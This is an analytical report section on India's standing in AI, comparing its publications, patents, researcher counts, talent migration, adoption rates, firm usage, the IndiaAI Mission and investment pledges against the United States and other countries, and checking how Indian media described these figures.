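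South Korea's move of 13 places doesn't contradict the weaker claim that AI use rises with income across the world. In a ranking of more than 100 countries, it changes the correlation of 0.83 by only about 0.001. South Korea was also rich already, with near-universal internet access, millions of computers and many office workers. Laos has much less of all three, and although its rate of AI use grew by 31% between early 2025 and early 2026, it reached only 7.8%.

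## India: many researchers, few patents and disputed talent flows

India had 7.55% of the world's AI publications in 2024, second to China and just ahead of the United States at 7.29%. India also has the second-largest number of AI authors and inventors in Zeki's data, which exclude China. It is much further behind on highly cited papers, patents and investment, and AI use there is slightly below the world average.

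| Measure | India | United States | India's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | about 19,500 | about 18,800 | 2nd |
| 100 most-cited AI publications of 2024 | 4 | 46 | last of the ten places shown |
| Granted AI patents, 2024 | about 530 | 15,920 | not ranked |
| AI authors and inventors, 2025 | 50,460 | 220,520 | 2nd of 21 |
| Private AI investment, 2025 | $4.09 billion | $285.9 billion | 6th |
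| Newly funded AI companies, 2025 | 108 | 1,953 | 4th |
| Adoption rate, second half of 2025 | 15.7% | 28.3% | 63rd or 64th of 147 |

Most of these figures are totals, and India is much further behind per person. It produces about 13 AI publications a year per million inhabitants, compared with 55 in the United States. It has 3.5 AI authors and inventors per 100,000, compared with 64.8.

### Papers, citations and patents

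India's lead over the United States in publications, about 670 papers, is too small to mean much because some 101,000 papers from 2024 have no known country.

India's share of publications fell by 18% in a year, from the 9.2% that the previous edition of the AI Index reported for 2023. North America's share fell by 21%, and Stanford HAI puts the decline for the United States alone at three percentage points, which would be a relative fall of closer to 30%. Missing affiliations probably caused most of these falls, and India may have moved ahead partly because more American papers lost their affiliation data.

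The count also covers only English-language work. Indian academics write nearly all their research in English, so the count omits less of their work than of work by researchers in China, Japan or Brazil.

Four Indian publications from 2024 made the list of the 100 most cited. That is about one in 4,900, compared with one in 410 American publications and one in 1,120 Chinese ones. The count could easily have been two or seven by chance, but even seven would leave India's rate far behind.

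The patent gap is even wider. In 2024, China's patent office granted about two AI patents for every Chinese AI publication, while India's granted one for every 37 Indian publications. Each patent is attributed to the office that first grants it, so this ratio partly reflects where companies seek protection.

Much of India's engineering takes place in the local offices of foreign companies, which often patent first in their home country. Basu (2026), in *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low*, reports that these offices employed 2.36 million people in 2025, up from 1.9 million a year earlier. That figure includes professionals who don't work on AI. Indian law also excludes algorithms and computer programs "per se" from patents, which gives software companies another reason to file elsewhere. Nobody has measured how many Indian inventions the American total includes, so the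 0.4% share is a poor guide to how inventive Indian engineers are.

### What kind of researchers India has

Many of the people Zeki counts in India are engineers without a research degree. Only 18.5% have a PhD, about the same as in Brazil and well below the other 19 countries. Another 34.5% have a master's degree, and 33.8% have a bachelor's.

| Country | AI authors and inventors | Share with a PhD | Implied number with a PhD |
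|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 42.0% | 92,600 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 51.1% | 17,600 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 25.8% | 12,500 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 36.6% | 11,500 |
| India | 50,460 | 18.5% | 9,300 |

Counting only people with a PhD moves India from second place to fifth. That fits its record of many papers but few highly cited ones. A PhD isn't necessary for building useful AI products, so the full total is a better measure of how many people Indian companies could hire.

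In LinkedIn's broader data, AI talent made up 1.01% of members in India in 2025, the same share as in Canada and higher than in the United States. According to Stanford HAI, India's share grew by 120% between 2019 and 2025, or about 14% a year. Only the United Arab Emirates' share grew faster.

### Whether AI talent is still leaving

The AI Index contradicts itself on whether India is losing AI researchers. The research chapter gives India the largest net outflow of any country in 2025, at −16.9, while the policy chapter describes India as "transitioning from a net exporter to a net absorber of talent". Both chapters use Zeki's data on authors and inventors.

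India's −16.9 is a 12-month rolling average, and the unit must be people per month. Multiplying any country's value by 12 gives almost exactly a whole number: −203 for India, −85 for Canada and 312 for the United States. India therefore lost a net 203 authors and inventors over the year, or 0.4% of its total.

Singapore and Israel lost larger shares of their authors and inventors than India did. Singapore lost a net 31 people, or 0.47% of its total, and Israel lost 23, or 0.44%. India is last in the chart mainly because it has far more people who could leave.

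The chart shows that India's outflow used to be much larger. Its vertical axis runs from −350 to 50 for India, compared with −40 to 40 for most countries, which implies that net departures once exceeded 300 a month. The outflow has shrunk by roughly 95% from that low, but it has not reversed.

The policy chapter's wording is premature because India was not yet a net absorber in 2025, when departures still exceeded arrivals by about 17 a month.

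"Absorber" also misdescribes the change, because Stanford HAI notes that cross-border movement has declined in both directions. If monthly departures from India fell from 350 to 30 and arrivals fell from 40 to 13, for example, the net flow would improve from −310 to −17. India would be keeping more of its researchers without attracting more from abroad.

Most of the change probably comes from the United States, the main destination for Indian AI researchers. The US net inflow fell from a peak of 324.6 a month in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, a drop about as large as the improvement in India's figure. In September 2025 the US government introduced a $100,000 fee for many new H-1B work visas, most of which go to Indians. The fee came too late to explain much of the decline, but it could reduce departures further in 2026.

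Some of the decline may also disappear as Zeki updates its data. Zeki identifies people from their published work, so a researcher who moved in late 2025 might not show up in a new country until they publish a paper there. A delay like this would lower recent counts of arrivals and departures everywhere, which is the pattern in the data.

LinkedIn's figures also show a net loss, but not the same sharp improvement. India lost a net 1.28 AI workers per 10,000 LinkedIn members in 2025. It had 101 AI workers per 10,000 members, so the loss was about 1.3% of the country's AI workers, three times the rate for Zeki's authors and inventors. The axis for India in LinkedIn's chart goes down only to −2, so the loss can't have been much worse at any time since 2021. The two sources cover different people, so a change in American research hiring could sharply reduce the number of authors who emigrate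 but have little effect on engineers who move to Dubai or London.

The exact LinkedIn figure is doubtful because Stanford HAI prints two conflicting charts of the same measure for the same year. Canada is at 1.23 in one and 0.07 in the other. India appears only in the second, because the first shows just the 15 countries with the highest inflows. The lowest of those is Germany at 0.17, and India must have been below that, so the first chart also rules out a large net inflow.

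Emigration hardly slows the growth of the workforce at home. It removes 1.3% of the group a year, while the group's share of LinkedIn members grows by 14% a year. The loss may still hurt Indian universities, because the people who leave are probably among the most qualified.

### Adoption and the number of users

India's adoption rate rose from 14.2% in the first half of 2025 to 15.7% in the second, an increase of about 1.5 percentage points, or around 10% of the earlier rate. *India ranks 64th globally in AI adoption* (2026) incorrectly gives the increase as 1.4 per cent. BOOM's *India Stands 63rd Among 147 Countries In AI Adoption* reports a rank one place higher from the same Microsoft research, possibly because of a tie.

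India's adoption rate of 15.7% is high for a country with a GDP per capita under $3,000. Economies below $5,000 averaged 10.5% in the first half of 2025, nearly four points below India's rate in the same period.

Microsoft's report on the first quarter of 2026 gives no rate of AI use for India, but its other figures imply that the rate must have been between 15.7% and about 17.7%. The upper limit follows from India's absence from the 15 economies where AI use grew fastest after the first half of 2025, the slowest of which grew by 24.6%. The lower limit follows from China's gain of 0.1 points, which was the smallest anywhere. According to IT之家, the Global South reached 16.2% in the second quarter. If India has kept pace, its rate was about 18% by mid-2026.

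Even a low rate makes India one of the largest users of AI, because it has about a billion people aged 15 to 64:

15.7% × 1 billion ≈ 157 million users

India has more than twice as many AI users as the United States, which has about 60 million. India would match the American total with an adoption rate of only 6%. By Microsoft's figures, India and China have almost the same number of users, though Microsoft very probably undercounts China.

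OpenAI's figures are consistent with this estimate. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India, more than in any other country except the United States. That was about 11% of ChatGPT's 900 million users worldwide. India has nearly 18% of the world's people, so its use of ChatGPT per person was below the world average.

Claude shows the same contrast more sharply. A country's share of Claude use equals its usage index multiplied by its share of the working-age population in the countries Anthropic covers, which do not include China:

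- India: 0.27 × about 27% ≈ 7% of Claude use
- United States: 3.62 × about 6% ≈ 22% of Claude use

India was the second-largest user of Claude in August 2025, although its use was only about a quarter of what would be expected for its population.

Microsoft may undercount India too. Most of the country's web traffic comes from phones, which Microsoft's method covers poorly. India is also the largest market for WhatsApp, which includes Meta's AI assistant. In 2025 Indians could try other AI services for free. OpenAI offered a year of its ChatGPT Go subscription, and the telecom companies Airtel and Jio gave customers access to paid AI products from Perplexity and Google.

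### Employees and companies

Surveys of Indian employees give much higher figures than Microsoft's adoption rate. IANS's *4 in 5 Indian employees use AI weekly, highest in the world* (2026) reports that in a survey by the payroll company ADP, 80% of Indian employees used AI several times a week and 41% used it daily, the highest rates of any country surveyed. Daily use reached 54% in large companies.

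The 80% and 15.7% figures don't conflict, because they describe different populations. Most Indian workers are self-employed or do casual work, often on farms. Only about a fifth, or about 130 million people, have a regular salaried job. If 80% of them used AI, those users would make up only about 10% of the working-age population. The survey probably covers an even narrower group, because people who answer workplace surveys are more likely to have office jobs.

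Rediff's *India's AI Professionals Redefine Workflows, Outpacing Global Peers* (2026) reports that, in a Microsoft survey on AI use at work, 32% of AI users in India run AI agents for multi-step tasks, twice the global average. Microsoft sells such agents, and its customers include large Indian IT companies such as Infosys, TCS and Wipro.

Indian companies are less enthusiastic about AI than their employees. In a World Bank survey published in October 2026 and reported by Basu, 23.4% of Indian firms used AI, compared with 42.7% of American firms. Only 3.5% of Indian firms paid for AI software, compared with 23.1% of American ones.

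| | India | United States | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 23.4% | 42.7% | 1.8 |
| Firms that pay for AI | 3.5% | 23.1% | 6.6 |
| Paying firms as a share of firms that use AI | 15% | 54% | 3.6 |

Indian firms that use AI mostly rely on free tools. Free tools are good enough for drafting emails or translating documents, but a company that wants to connect AI to its own records usually has to pay. The survey's adoption index, which takes account of advanced uses as well as purchases, gives India 0.27 and the United States 0.85. (India's score on the Claude usage index is also 0.27, but this is a coincidence.)

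### How Indian outlets described the country's position

Indian coverage in May 2026, the month after the AI Index came out, was mostly upbeat. On 29 May, Rediff's *India Emerges As A Leader In Digital Economy And AI* (2026) reported that the country "ranks fourth globally in AI performance". This ranking does not come from the AI Index, which has no overall score for countries. India is fourth in the Index for newly funded AI companies, but its position on other measures ranges from second to below 60th, so any overall rank depends on the choice of measures and their weights.

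Two days earlier, Rediff's *Why India Is Set To Spearhead Global AI Deployment* (2026) quoted a senior Microsoft executive's view that India is "uniquely positioned to lead the next phase of global AI deployment". The executive cited India's many developers, rapid adoption by companies, and digital public infrastructure (shared government systems for things like identity and payments).

The Index supports the first reason, since India ranks second in AI authors and inventors. The World Bank survey contradicts the second, at least for ordinary firms. The third is hard to check because Stanford HAI finds little comparable data on how countries use such infrastructure for AI. Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion to India, so its executives also have a commercial reason for optimism.

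Articles about adoption rates were more sober. In January, *India ranks 64th globally in AI adoption* said that India "continued to trail other large economies", including China, Germany, Japan and the United States. India did trail all four in the share of people who use AI, although China's rate was only 0.6 percentage points higher. But India has more AI users than Germany, Japan and the United States combined.

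Many Indian politicians and journalists also cite India's third-place ranking in Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a website that the AI Index team maintains separately from the annual report. The tool combines dozens of indicators into one score, and users can change the weight of each. In the late 2025 version, which uses 2024 data, India scored 21.6 out of 100, behind the United States (78.6) and China (37.0) and ahead of fourth-placed South Korea (17.2).

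Stanford HAI's tool ranks India third, but India scored much closer to South Korea than to China. The ranking measures overall AI activity, not how many people use AI or how well prepared a country is. At Davos in January 2026, however, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, cited Stanford as ranking India third for AI preparedness. The ranking may change, because Stanford HAI plans to add complete country results from the 2026 data to the tool by the end of 2026.

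### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian government's main AI programme is the IndiaAI Mission. The cabinet approved it in March 2024 with a budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.25 billion) over five years. The programme pays for computing power, datasets, training and domestic AI models.

The mission relies on private data centre companies, which offer their AI chips through a government portal, rather than on one large national supercomputer. The government pays up to 40% of the price for approved start-ups, universities and public bodies. By early 2026 the portal had more than 38,000 chips, compared with an original target of 10,000. The average price was about 65 rupees (roughly 70 US cents) an hour, far below usual commercial rates.

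This arrangement helps explain why the AI Index lists only two state-backed supercomputers in South Asia, since chips in private data centres may not count. If all of the programme's 38,000 chips were as powerful as an H100, they would make up only 0.2% of the world's AI computing capacity. The number of chips on offer doesn't show how much researchers use them.

Spending has been slower than planned. The government set aside 2,000 crore rupees for the mission in the 2025–26 budget, later cut that to 800 crore, and allocated 1,000 crore for 2026–27. At that pace, the mission would take about a decade to spend its full budget.

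The mission has chosen 12 organisations to build AI models. The best known is Sarvam, a start-up in Bangalore that received access to 4,096 H100 chips. Its first large release, in May 2025, was adapted from a model by the French company Mistral, and critics pointed out that hardly anyone had downloaded it. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models it had trained from scratch, the larger with 105 billion parameters, and released both for download the following month. BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented a 17-billion-parameter model for India's 22 official languages.

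The AI Index's chart of notable models for 2025 shows none from India. Sarvam's May 2025 release was early enough to be counted, but Epoch AI's snapshot is from 12 February 2026, a few days before Sarvam and BharatGen presented their newer models. Sarvam's larger model has about a tenth as many parameters as the world's largest models, so it is unlikely to match them on difficult general tasks. Better performance in Indian languages would be a more realistic aim and matter more to people who don't speak English well.

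### Investment and the AI Impact Summit

Sarvam and BharatGen presented their models at the India AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026. The summit was the fourth in a series of international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023, and the first in the Global South. The earlier meetings focused first on safety and then on economic opportunity. India put more weight on access to computing power and on uses of AI in farming, health and education.

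At the end of the summit, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration. It is voluntary and sets no binding targets. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration of the Paris summit a year earlier.

The largest announcements were about data centres. Vaishnaw said infrastructure pledges totalled more than $250 billion. The Indian conglomerate Reliance promised about $110 billion over seven years, and Adani promised $100 billion by 2035. Foreign companies had already made large commitments, including more than $35 billion from Amazon by 2030 for AI and logistics.

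These sums are not comparable with the $4.09 billion of private investment reported in the AI Index. That figure, from Quid, covers money that AI companies raised in 2025, while the pledges are plans to build facilities and buy equipment over many years. Some companies will probably spend less than they promised. Data centres in India could also serve customers abroad, so they might not raise AI use among Indians.

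Private investment in Indian AI companies was $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Basu, and more than tripled in 2025. The world total rose by 127.5%, so India's share increased from about 0.8% to 1.2%. More than a quarter of the investment that Quid has recorded for India since 2013 came in 2025. A few large deals can change a total of this size considerably, so one year is not enough to establish a trend. The World Bank found that only 3.5% of Indian firms pay for AI, which suggests that Indian AI companies will have to find many of their customers abroad or persuade Indian firms to pay for products that are better than free chatbots.
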